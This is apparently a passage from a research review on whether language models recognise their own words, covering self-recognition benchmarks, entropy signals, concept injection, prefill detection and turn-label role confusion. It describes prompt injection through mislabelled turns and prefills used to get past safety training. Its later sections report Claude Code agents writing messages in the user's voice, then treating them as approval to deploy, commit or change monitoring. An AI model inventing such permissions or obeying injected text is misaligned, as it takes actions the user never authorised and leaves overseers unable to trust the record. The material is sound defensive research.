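St. Amand and colleagues ran the tests in several forms on up to 21 models, and the form explained much of the disagreement. Models usually did better when they saw two texts than when they saw one, because a pair gives them more text and lets them compare styles directly. But paired scores also varied more, because models tended to identify the better text as their own.

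St. Amand and colleagues tested whether models could pick out their own text when it was paired with another model's. They compared the results with ratings from Arena, a public site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A model's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 rating points by which it outranked the other writer. When the two had equal ratings, accuracy averaged 60%. On this trend, a model would score about 90% against a writer rated 200 points below it and about 30% against one rated 200 points above. The second score is well below chance because the model usually identifies the stronger model's text as its own. When the researchers asked which text was better, instead of which was the model's own, the models made very similar choices.

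The 60% accuracy at equal ratings is therefore the more informative figure. The ratings explained only a quarter to a third of the variation in accuracy, and 21 of 23 set-ups scored above 50% against writers of equal strength, so models can still recognise their own text to some extent when quality is no guide. How well they do so depends on where the text appears. Some tests put all the text in a single user message, while others presented each text as an earlier reply under the assistant's label. The table gives St. Amand and colleagues' accuracy estimates at equal ratings, where chance is 50%.

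| What the model sees | Average of models | Claude Opus 4.1 | Qwen 3.0 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two texts in a user message | 60% | 72% | 78% |
| Two texts as assistant replies | 60% | 79% | 72% |
| One text in a user message | 54% | 62% | 51% |
| One text as an assistant reply | 52% | 54% | 52% |

The averages cover 23 set-ups for user messages and 12 for assistant replies. Qwen's large advantage in paired tests almost vanishes when it sees only one text. The last row most closely matches an agent reading its own record, where each earlier step appears once, under the assistant's label. Every model in that row scored within five points of chance. If somebody replaced one of an agent's earlier replies with another model's, the agent probably could not tell from the writing alone.

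Differences in test design explain most of the conflict among the earlier results. The favourable findings came mainly from tests that paired a model's text with another writer's, often a human's, which is easier to distinguish. Bai and colleagues used single texts by ten AI models, and models that learn from similar data in similar ways tend to write alike. They also asked models to pick the writer's name from a list, which requires information about the other nine models too.

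*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 15 abilities, including self-recognition. Each model continued a text from its first 128 characters, then saw its continuation beside the original human one, labelled "Entity 1" and "Entity 2". In one task, it had to say which entity it was. In another, it matched two new texts to the same two writers. Only the first task is about self-recognition, because a model can do the second by comparing styles, without any idea that it is one of the writers.

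Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score in AwarenessBench and was the only model to score above 50 out of 100 on every ability. In self-recognition, guessing scores 50. The median model scored far below people on self-awareness as a whole, but the human score for self-recognition was assumed to be 100% because all three people in a pilot study had found the task easy.

### Confidence after the model's own words

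The second kind of recognition appears in the probabilities a model gives to the next token, without anyone asking the model about the text. Surprise and entropy describe these probabilities. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Entropy is the average surprise over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so it is low when the model is confident. Both are measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

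Take the text "Delete the old orders" again, and suppose the model gives "table" a probability of 0.7, "rows" 0.2 and "after" 0.1. If "table" comes next, the surprise is −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats. For "rows" it is 1.61, and for "after" 2.30. The entropy is the average surprise, weighted by probability: 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.80 nats.

When software draws tokens from the model's own probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy of those probabilities. A different writer who chose "after" 60% of the time and the other two words 20% each would produce an average surprise of about 1.77 nats, more than twice as high. High surprise is therefore a sign that somebody else is writing, but not a certain one, because a writer who always chose "table" would produce only 0.36 nats, less than the model's own average.

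G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how a model's entropy changes when it reads its own text. The chat model Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own replies in a chat and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. But web pages differ from chat replies in many ways besides authorship, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the model recognises its own text.

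In a better-controlled test, G. and Lindsey had Llama and four other chat models answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and then measured Llama's entropy as it read all the answers. They presented the answers as assistant turns, as user turns and as plain text. In all three formats, Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. Labelling other models' answers as assistant turns also lowered Llama's entropy on them, but by less.

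Llama's answers might have been easier for any model to predict, so G. and Lindsey repeated the measurement, giving each of five models all five models' answers in the assistant's turn. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own text, which could not happen if one model's writing were the most predictable for all of them. The effect also appeared when the models all played the same character, such as a pirate.

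Among models of about 2 billion parameters, entropy was roughly as high on their own text as on others'. The gap widened in larger models and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion parameters. This is larger than it sounds because the gap applies at every token, and entropy on chat replies is often already close to zero.

### What each stage of training adds

Llama's base model showed no such gap on the same answers, but that result is weaker than it looks because the chat model wrote the "own" answers. The open OLMo-3 models allowed a cleaner test, because their developers released the 32-billion-parameter model at four points in its training. G. and Lindsey measured each of the four versions on its own text and on other models' text.

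The base version's entropy was essentially the same on its own text as on other models' text. The next version had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In the assistant's turn, its entropy was lower on its own text than on other models' text, but elsewhere it was higher on its own text. The third version had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the better of two given answers more likely and the worse one less likely. Its entropy was lower on its own text in all three presentations. The last version had added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which widened the gap further, mostly outside the assistant's turn.

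The first two of these stages use fixed text prepared in advance. The model therefore learned to react to its own text without being trained on it, which G. and Lindsey find surprising. They suggest that post-training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, so its own replies contain fewer surprising tokens, which in turn makes it more confident still.

### How one token changes the next prediction

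To test the link between surprise and confidence, G. and Lindsey took a fixed piece of text and recorded the entropy of the model's prediction, H. They then added one possible next token, whose surprise was S, and recorded the entropy of the following prediction, H′. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the model's first choice to unlikely ones. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

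(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The left side is the relative change in entropy, so −0.25 means that entropy fell by a quarter. The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprise, which is the token's surprise minus its expected value under the model, divided by that expected value. The slope a is the sensitivity of entropy to excess surprise. The constant β is the relative change in entropy when the token is exactly as surprising as expected, so that excess surprise is zero.

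In the example above, H is 0.80 nats. Suppose, using invented values, that a is 0.2 and β is −0.3 in a chat and 0 on web text. If the next token is "table", the relative excess surprise is (0.36 − 0.80) / 0.80 = −0.55. In a chat, the relative change in entropy is 0.2 × (−0.55) − 0.3 = −0.41, so entropy falls to 0.47 nats. On web text the change is −0.11, so entropy falls to 0.71. If the next token is the unlikely "after", the relative excess surprise is (2.30 − 0.80) / 0.80 ≈ 1.88, so entropy rises to 0.86 nats in a chat and 1.10 on web text.

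The slope was similar for the chat model in a chat, the chat model on web text and the base model on web text, so even a base model becomes more confident after predictable tokens and less confident after surprising ones. The constant was strongly negative in a chat and close to zero in the other two cases. Post-training therefore also raised confidence in the chat format, whether or not the latest token was easy to predict. Chat formatting and surprise both affect entropy, but neither directly shows who wrote the text.

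G. and Lindsey also found that the model's activations encode how surprising the latest token was. Pushing the activations towards the pattern for high surprise raised the entropy of the model's next prediction, and pushing them towards low surprise lowered it. The activations also contained a pattern for that entropy, but pushing along it changed almost nothing. A model can therefore hold a quantity in its activations without using it. Some of Ye's networks could do the reverse and use their actions without holding a readable record of them.

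### Familiar text or one's own text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argued in 2024 that models favour their own writing when they judge quality because they prefer familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is the exponential of a text's average surprise. If a model gave every token in a text a probability of 0.7, the perplexity would be 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4. Text that a model has written tends to have low perplexity for that model, so the model would favour it even without recognising it as its own.

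Ackerman and Panickssery's results do not fit this explanation if it is also meant to cover explicit claims of authorship. In one of their collections, the model's own continuation had a lower perplexity than the human one in 99% of pairs, so a model that chose the less surprising text would have been right almost every time. The model they tested did much worse, and its choices barely correlated with perplexity.

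G. and Lindsey suggest that both results can hold because confidence and explicit verdicts depend on different mechanisms. As evidence, they asked Llama-3.1-70B whether someone had prefilled its answer, and found they could reverse its verdict by altering some of its activations. The whole effect came from the part of the alteration that lay outside the directions for surprise and entropy. On this view, perplexity could influence which text a model prefers, while something like the authorship vector determines which text it identifies as its own.

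The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The question about prefills concerned an answer in the same conversation, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery's texts came from outside the conversation. The authorship vector came from a much smaller and older model, and nobody has shown that the larger one uses the same mechanism. St. Amand and colleagues' fine-tuning also suggests that familiarity does not fully explain self-preference. Training GPT-OSS to answer "mine" about Qwen's text raised its ranking of that text, although the training did not teach it to write like Qwen.

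Whether the surprise signal counts as a self-model depends on what it represents. The case for it is that it is internal, affects what the model does next, and compares the text with the model's own predictions. In that last respect it resembles the comparator in the brain. But the brain's comparator has a copy of a command that nobody else receives, whereas a language model's prediction depends only on its parameters and the text so far. Another instance of the same model would therefore compute the same surprise, and the surprise would also be the same if a person typed the words that the model would have produced.

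Familiar text written by people can also have low surprise for a model. In the experiment by Ardoin and colleagues, perplexity separated a model's summaries from human ones almost perfectly when the prompt was available. Without the prompt, it did no better than chance for three models. For the fourth, the human summaries tended to have lower perplexity, possibly because that model had seen them in training. Perplexity therefore measures how familiar a text is, and it is evidence of authorship only when the model's own text is the more familiar.

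One finding suggests that more than familiarity is involved. G. and Lindsey gave a chat model conversations in the same format, in which the assistant's turns were written either by that model or by another. The activation patterns for surprise pointed in almost unrelated directions in the two cases, as did those for entropy, even when the levels of surprise or entropy matched. The model therefore processes its own text differently in some way that the amount of surprise does not capture. G. and Lindsey leave open whether it might be detecting its own style, its usual character, or a match with what it had intended to write.

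### Newer models and longer tasks

Most of these experiments used models well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. The entropy results come from open models from around the Llama 3.1 generation, and the newest systems in the broadest tests of explicit recognition date from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Recognition in paired tests rose with a model's rating, and the entropy gap rose with its size, so newer models may well show better recognition and a larger gap. However, part of the rise in paired tests comes from stronger models picking the better text as their own.

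*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of more recent open models. The test varied only the turn label on a message, not who had written it. Seven of 25 models recognised messages under the assistant's label as their own.

None of these experiments tests the mixed contexts that agents work in, where their own text alternates with long stretches of files, tool results and messages from others. G. and Lindsey do not know how the entropy effect behaves in such a mixture. Short passages are also hard to recognise. "Delete the old orders table" has five words and no distinctive style, and it would be an unsurprising request from any developer. Even if Ana's agent ran on a model that was good at recognising its own essays, it would have had little to go on when that line came back as a user's message.

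## How models judge whether an output was intended

A single word is too short to recognise by its style, but a person who says the wrong word can usually tell that it was a slip because they know what they meant to say. A language model might do something similar. Before it produces a word, its activations contain information about which words are likely to come next, and later computations can use this information. If the information works like an intention, the model could compare it with the word that appeared in its reply.

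Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this on the company's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025.

### A word the model did not choose

Lindsey showed models a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey then filled in the reply for them with a random word, such as "bread", and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

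Lindsey then tried to change that answer with concept injection, which adds the activation pattern of a known concept to a model's internal state. To find the pattern for bread, Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average of the activations recorded the same way for 100 other words. Lindsey added the result to the activations on the sentence about the clock, which comes before the word "bread" in the conversation. The text stayed the same, but the model's internal state now resembled that of a model about to talk about bread.

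After this change, Claude Opus 4.1 tended to accept the word as intended and gave reasons for having thought of it. In the "bread" example, the model offered a far-fetched connection to the sentence and then backed away from it. In another example, the connection was plausible and the model stood by it. Neither reason can be true, because Lindsey had chosen both words. Similarly, students in Wegner and Wheatley's experiment could believe they had intended a forced stop if they had just heard the object's name.

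To measure the effect, Lindsey used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, and counted how often the model disowned the word. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the answers. Injecting the matching concept lowered this "apology rate" in a certain range of layers. Several checks helped to narrow down why:

- Lindsey also injected a random concept that did not match the word, in case any disturbance made the model more likely to accept it. The matching concept had the larger effect.
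- Lindsey asked the model to copy out the sentence during injection, to make sure that the added pattern had not simply overwritten the text.
- When Lindsey injected the matching concept after the word, into the question about whether it was an accident, the apology rate did not fall in the same way. The concept had to be present before the word.

The effect was strongest just over halfway through the layers of Opus 4.1. In a separate experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Detection worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model, where injection did not affect the apology rate. Judging whether a word was intended and reporting an injected thought therefore seem to rely on different mechanisms.

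Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest drop in apologies among the Claude models Lindsey tested, and many of the others showed smaller drops. Each model's figure is its best result over all the layers and injection strengths Lindsey tried, so chance could account for some of the smaller drops. The models differ in post-training as well as general ability, which makes the ranking hard to interpret.

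### A topic chosen before the first word

Injected concepts are artificial, so experiments that use them don't show whether models form anything like an intention by themselves. G. and Lindsey looked for such intentions in Llama-3.1-70B, using eight pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt let the model choose the topic ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and the other specified it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting").

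G. and Lindsey first collected 50 answers to each open prompt from the chat model and 50 from the base model. In all eight domains, the chat model's answers covered fewer topics, and a larger share of them were about the most common topic. They conclude that the chat model commits to a topic before its first token. The counts alone show only that its choice is easy to predict, which can be true without a plan.

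A second experiment tests the role of the plan more directly. G. and Lindsey took the first few words of the model's own answer to a fixed prompt, such as "Haggis is", and used them as a prefill after each prompt. They then measured the model's average entropy between the 6th and the 300th token as it continued. In every domain, entropy was higher after the open prompt, where the prefill departed from the topic the model would probably have chosen. (One sentence in the body of the paper states the opposite, but the abstract, the section's heading and the plotted results all support the result given here.) The prefill was the same model-written text in both cases, so a difference in style cannot explain the result.

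The base model showed the opposite pattern. G. and Lindsey suggest that it had no settled topic to depart from, so a prefill about haggis only narrowed a wide range of possible answers.

### Changing the verdict by swapping what the model stored

G. and Lindsey then asked Llama directly about prefills. They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. It had to answer the question, look for signs of prefilling, and then judge whether the answer had been prefilled.

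For each token it reads, a language model stores intermediate results at every layer and uses them to process later tokens. G. and Lindsey replaced the results stored for the user's message with those from the other prompt in the pair. They could do this after the model had finished its answer, just as it began to check for signs of prefilling, leaving the answer and everything the model had stored about it unchanged.

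The swap could make the model falsely report a prefill. For example, when the model answers the open prompt about food by writing about pizza, with no prefill, it correctly reports that the answer is its own. If its stored results for the user's message are replaced with those from "Describe haggis", it reports a prefill. The swap caused this error in all eight domains for at least one timing, and in five of them when it began at the first token of the answer.

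The swap could also hide a real prefill. G. and Lindsey tested this in the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection. Before the swap, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. They then replaced the stored results with those from the prompt that matched the prefill.

| Topic left open | Topic of the prefill | Probability of "prefilled" after the swap |
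|---|---|---|
| Food | Haggis | Below 0.01 |
| Sport | Hockey | Below 0.01 |
| Art form | Sculpture | Below 0.01 |
| Technology | Artificial intelligence | Below 0.01 |
| Chemical element | Mercury | 0.16 |

The remaining three domains were historical figures, philosophers and inventions.

The earlier finding that these verdicts do not depend on surprise comes from this experiment. G. and Lindsey measured how the swap changed the information that later tokens drew from the user's message, and split that change into two parts. The part along the directions for surprise and entropy did not affect the verdict. The finding holds only if those directions capture all of the model's surprise signal.

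The model's explanations are a poor guide to how it reaches its verdict. In one transcript, Llama correctly flagged a prefilled description of the colour blue, citing its first sentence as more poetic than the model's usual tone. Its instructions had suggested looking for changes of style. But the swaps reversed verdicts without changing a word of the answer, so style cannot have decided them.

### Looking back, working it out again, or spotting an unlikely speaker

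These results fit more than one account of how a model judges whether it intended an output. It could compare the output with a stored prediction of what it was about to say. It could work out afresh, when asked, what it would have said. Or it could ignore its plans and judge whether the output sounds like something the assistant would say.

Lindsey favours the explanation that models look back at their earlier predictions, at least for Opus 4 and 4.1. The proposed mechanism uses attention, the operation by which a model finds relevant earlier tokens. The word in the reply would act as a search query, and the prediction stored just before it as the entry to be matched. A poor match would suggest that the word was unintended. Lindsey notes that such a check is useful to post-trained models because people often use prefills to get round safety training.

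Both interventions changed the model's verdict without changing the text, which is evidence against the model working out its answer again from the text alone. But a model that works out its answer again would also draw on its stored activations. If the activations on the sentence about the clock contain "bread", the model could arrive at "bread" again. Lindsey accepts that there is a range of possibilities between consulting the original text and consulting a finished plan. The effect peaked midway through the layers, which fits something in between.

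The swap has a similar weakness. It replaces everything the model stored about the user's message, including the question. After the swap, the model in effect looks up "Describe haggis" and finds an answer about pizza, so it could report a prefill merely because the answer does not fit the question. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the model also reported the prefill before any swap, when an answer about haggis fitted the request to think of a food. It must have had some expectation about how its answer would begin, whether stored or worked out again.

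A blogger who writes as kindgracekind objects to the method itself, because an injected concept may change what a model reports about its earlier word without showing how an unaltered model reaches its judgment. The blogger proposes a test without editing activations, in which a model generates text after a few extra spaces and is then asked to detect insertions both with and without the spaces. Removing the spaces changes the position of every token but keeps the words the same, which should disturb the match between the text and the model's original predictions. If detection gets worse, the match probably matters. Otherwise, the model may simply be recognising a speaker.

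Other experiments show that models often do judge the speaker. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) prefilled the start of ten open models' replies to harmful requests, then asked the models Lindsey's question word for word. Where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models claimed an average of 25.3% of the replies as intended. Qwen3-14B, which best separated these replies from its ordinary ones, still claimed 12.7%.

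When the models disowned a reply, they often cited safety rules or said that they had not intended it. In six models, Nguyen and colleagues then removed the activation direction most closely tied to refusing requests. Those models then claimed prefilled and ordinary replies as their own at almost the same rate. Much of their apparent memory of what they had intended was therefore a judgment about what they would be willing to say. The wording of the question also mattered. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, three of the Qwen models almost always said no, whether or not anyone had.

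More capable models also rely on clues about the speaker. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some recent models can often tell when someone has inserted an assistant turn, but their success depends heavily on the setting. Models were more likely to report an insertion when its style didn't match their own, whereas a mismatch in preferences mainly made them return to their usual answer, often without reporting anything. Some models were more likely to claim a coding job as their own if it had succeeded, and hidden formatting marks also affected their judgments. Using clues like these does not require access to a stored plan, since anyone reading the transcript could do it.

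The three accounts probably each describe part of what models do. A random word such as "bread" neither breaks a safety rule nor sounds out of character for an assistant, so the most natural explanation is that the model compares it with the word it expected. For a long reply to a harmful request, the speaker's character is a much easier clue to use.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it was

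If models consult stored activations to judge their own words, they should also be able to report something about those activations when asked. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model that by default denies that anything was injected. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange, whose text they had fixed in advance, and stopped before asking about the injection, so the model could answer correctly only by using its stored activations.

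With a plain question, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document explaining how a language model could access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and was 0.8% without one. If half the trials contain an injection, the model would be right about 70% of the time, the average of 39.9% with an injection and 99.2% without one. Filler text of the same length helped much less for this version of the question.

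The model's activations contained information about the injection even when its answer didn't reflect it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues translated the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next word. With the document, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% near the 60th of the 64 layers, then fell sharply in the last few. The model also picked the injected concept from a list of nine better than chance. Its choices carried 1.05 bits of information with the document and 0.61 without it, out of a maximum of 3.17 (log₂ 9) for nine equally likely concepts.

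These results depend strongly on the prompt. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document cut detection accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Injection also changed Qwen's answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. A model that answers "yes" when asked about injection may therefore be partly reacting to a general disturbance.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. The most common wrong guess was "apple", which made up 74.8% of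 Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's.

The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models could read the injected concept, even their wrong guesses should be related to it. Qwen also gave its wrong guesses about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones took up to about 43 words. In another test, Lederman and Mahowald placed the injected word in the model's earlier reply, so that it said "Bread." where it would normally have said "Ok." The visible word helped the models name the injected concept more than it helped them detect the injection. Qwen's naming improved by at most 17.7 percentage points, and its detection by at most 11.4.

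Lederman and Mahowald compare this with the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of how people explain themselves. People may be right that something influenced them, but their explanation of what it was is often a plausible guess. Claude's reasons for saying "bread" fit this pattern. But the comparison between a word and an earlier plan must depend partly on content, because a matching concept made Opus 4.1 more willing to accept the word than a random concept did. Detecting a disturbance and checking a word against a plan seem to be separate abilities, as the difference between the two layers in Lindsey's experiments also suggests.

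*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how one model, Gemma3-27B, detects an injected concept. Some of its features act as gates that produce the answer "no" by default. Features in earlier layers respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch the gates off, which lets the model answer "yes". The model names the concept using largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

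The base model could not tell whether there had been an injection. It reported one about 40% of the time either way. In another family of models, Macar and colleagues found that the ability first appeared with direct preference optimisation, not with supervised fine-tuning. This seems to be because preference training contrasts a better answer with a worse one.

Removing the refusal direction from Gemma raised its detection rate for injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Nguyen and colleagues found that the same kind of change removed nearly all of their models' ability to tell prefilled replies from ordinary ones. Refusal training therefore seems to suppress a model's reports of injected concepts while giving it a basis for disowning harmful words.

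None of these studies establishes that a model represents its own state as its own. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe a critique by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, who found that models could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to their input. On that view, apparent introspection may be a general ability to detect anomalies, wherever they come from. A model with only that ability could report that something was wrong with a reply, but not whether someone else had written it.

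### How much a stored plan can show

The check that Lindsey and G. describe compares a model's words with a plan the model formed before producing them, and in that respect it resembles the brain's comparator. Neither the plan nor the comparison has to represent an author. The check only needs to measure how closely the words match the stored information about which words were likely.

Such a check can go wrong in both directions even if nobody tampers with the activations. Suppose a model asked to think of a food would say "pizza" 60% of the time and "haggis" 3% of the time, and that half the time a researcher inserts one of 20 foods, each equally likely. If the answer is "pizza", the chance that the model chose it is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or about 92%. If the answer is "haggis", the chance is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.05), or 37.5%. A model that knew these probabilities exactly would do best to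 deny choosing "haggis", and it would be wrong three times in eight. It would also accept every "pizza" that the researcher had inserted. If the researcher chose foods with the same probabilities as the model, knowing them would not help the model tell its own answers from inserted ones.

Another instance that received the same conversation would have essentially the same plan and surprise signal, so it should be just as likely to call the word intended. This is true whether the model looks back or works out its answer again. In ordinary use, the check can therefore show at most that this model would probably have said the word at this point, not that this instance said it.

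The plan also lasts only as long as the text around it stays in the context window. When Ana's agent wrote "Delete the old orders table" in its summary, the whole job was still in context, and the model's stored results included whatever had led to that line. The summary then replaced the history, so the model computed new activations from the summary alone, and these no longer contained the plan behind the line.

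## How turn labels settle who said what

Ana's agent no longer had its plan for the line about the table, but it still had the turn label above that line. For most of what an agent reads, the turn label is the main record in the context window of who produced the words, and software outside the model maintains it.

### A record kept outside the model

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's input as one continuous stream of text that contains both its own replies and everyone else's words. In a longer web write-up, Ye and colleagues contrast this with people, who do not receive their own thoughts through their ears.

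Turn labels began as a habit among users. Around 2020, a model given "What is 1+1?" might continue with "What is 2+2?" People got answers by typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, a pattern found in dialogues in the model's training text. ChatGPT turned these words into markers in 2022. If a user types a marker's characters, the provider's software can split them into ordinary tokens instead of a marker.

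Suppose the record of Ana's job includes this exchange. Under the user label, Ana asks whether the copy has finished. Under the assistant label, the agent requests a check, and under the tool label, a program returns "finished". The agent then reports this under the assistant label and asks, "Shall I delete the old table?" The next words in the record are "Yes, go ahead." Whether they count as Ana's permission depends on which label they appear under.

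| Label on "Yes, go ahead" | What the record then shows |
|---|---|
| User | Ana gave permission |
| Assistant | The agent answered its own question |
| Tool | A program's output happened to contain the words |
| None | The words are the end of the agent's own message |

Changing the words under a label is just as effective. If somebody replaced the agent's question with "I have deleted the old table", the next run of the model would receive that sentence as the agent's own report. Ye and colleagues write that if someone deletes a turn, the exchange never happened for the model, and that a rewritten reply becomes the model's new memory. A model can sometimes detect such a change, but it has no second copy of the record to check against.

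### Which speaker the model takes a passage to have

Labels settle who said what only if the model relies on them. To test this, Ye and colleagues trained probes on models' activations. For each model, they placed 1,250 passages of web text under each of five labels: system, user, assistant, tool, and a separate label for the reasoning that many models write before they reply. Because the words stayed the same, the probes could learn only how the label changes the activations. For any token, a trained probe gives a probability for each of the five labels. A 90% probability for "user" means the token's activations closely resemble those of text under the user label.

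The first test ran the open model gpt-oss-20b on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the probability for "reasoning" averaged 85% on the model's reasoning, 3% on the user's words and 5% on the replies. When the researchers removed every label, the average on the reasoning was still 83%. When they put the whole conversation under the user's label, the reasoning scored 85% for "reasoning" and only 2% for "user". The model internally represented text that sounded like its reasoning in much the same way, whatever the label.

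In a larger test on four models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and moved the users' words from the user's label to the tool's. If the label decided who was speaking, the probability for "user" should have dropped to about zero. It stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability for "tool" never exceeded 20%. The change lowered "user" from 99.7% to 87.6% in one model, and only from 88.2% to 85.2% in another. The label had some effect, but far less than the way the words sounded.

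The later a passage appeared in the context window, the less it registered as the system's, even when the system's label was added.

A probe can detect something that the model does not use, so its readings need to be linked to behaviour. Ye and colleagues found such a link in agents asked to summarise a web page containing a command. Over 1,000 trials, the agents obeyed the command 2% of the time when it registered least strongly as a user's words, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. The association is strong, but showing that the internal reading causes the obedience is harder. *Role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, an independent re-analysis on LessWrong that ran on a single consumer graphics card, was inconclusive on this point.

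A model trained to respect labels may not learn to use them in general. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models learn to tell speakers apart or only memorise familiar triggers. According to Ye and colleagues, the study found that a model can learn a shortcut, such as relying on the text's position.

The four models are much smaller than the leading systems, which may read labels better. Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models can now usually tell when someone else's text imitates their reasoning. However, they seem to do this by noticing that the text does not sound like them, which is again a judgment of style.

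### An agent that gave itself permission

An agent that judges who said something by how it sounds may mistake its own words for the user's if they sound like a user's. Dwyer first saw Claude Code do something like this on 27 January 2026. The words "Please deploy" came after Dwyer had asked for the five worst errors in the draft. The agent listed five real typos, then told itself, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is." When Dwyer questioned this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In a second case, the agent asked whether to repeat an incomplete search for cheap flights, then answered as if it were Dwyer, saying "That's enough, thanks!" and that he would look up the missing routes himself.

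*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collected some similar cases from other users in April. One Reddit user showed Claude writing "Tear down the H100 too", an order to give up an expensive AI chip, and then attributing the order to the user. In another user's transcript, Claude asked whether to commit its progress (save it to the project's history), then took its own words as the user's approval.

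Dwyer blamed a fault in the harness. If the harness had put some of the model's reasoning under the user's label, the model would have been reading the record correctly when it said the message was Dwyer's. The same mislabeling happened to Ana's agent, and it would explain the model's confidence.

But Dwyer added an update after readers reported the same behaviour in other programs and with other companies' models, including on ChatGPT's website. It seemed to happen most often when a conversation had nearly filled the context window. In May, a user of Cursor, another company's code editor that can run Claude, posted *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* on its forum. The agent had written text formatted as a dated message from the user, choosing option B, and had then responded to it as real. Two different programs could contain the same bug, but these cases have the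 model in common.

Young reports similar evidence in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*. Claude Code was checking on training runs in a loop when it began to write itself messages starting with "Human:". Some were instructions to change how it monitored the runs, and it followed them. Reasoning would not normally start with "Human:", so the model had probably written the user's side of the conversation itself.

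The two explanations are compatible because two things went wrong. The model wrote something in the user's voice, and later it took those words to be the user's. A labelling fault in the harness could explain the second error but not why the words sounded like a user. Role confusion could also explain the second error, even if every label was right, and Ye and colleagues cite Claude's habit as an example. Telling which happened in a given case requires the record exactly as the model received it, not a screenshot of the program's display. If "Please deploy" was under the assistant's label, the model misread the record. If it was under the user's label, the harness had corrupted the record.

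In at least one case in Young's thread, Claude agreed that the user had not written the message. The user was working with Claude Opus 4.6 when a notice arrived that a background agent had finished. The notice was followed by the words "Yes, please commit" and an instruction to change a default setting. The user stopped the agent and wrote that they had not typed that. Claude answered that the message had appeared to come from the user "but wasn't yours", and set it aside. It may have checked the record again, or it may have accepted what the user said.

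Another contributor worried that a model with this habit could invent a user's permission to skip a test, removing the conflict between following instructions and cutting corners.

### Moving the decision out of the text

Anthropic changed Claude Code in mid-2026 in ways that address both explanations. According to the notes for one release, the harness had mistakenly treated messages from scheduled tasks and other online services as if someone had typed them at the keyboard. It now treats them as notifications. In auto mode, where the program decides for itself whether many actions may go ahead, these messages can no longer approve an action that is waiting for permission.

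In a later release, Anthropic added a statement to notices about background tasks that no human input has occurred. Anthropic says this prevents "fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on", meaning approvals that the model made up. This fits the "Yes, please commit" case, where the invented answer followed such a notice. Anthropic does not explain in the release note why the model writes these approvals.

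The first fix works even if the model misreads its input, because the harness records how each message arrived. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), a review of 58 releases between 21 May and 19 July, describes the same principle in Claude Code. When one session passes a message to another, the message no longer carries the user's permission. An agent can assign work to a subagent, a helper it starts for part of a job, but the agent's messages do not count as a person's approval. If Ana's harness had worked this way and required approval for deletions, the summary could still have misled the model about what Ana wanted, but the harness would not have counted it as her approval.

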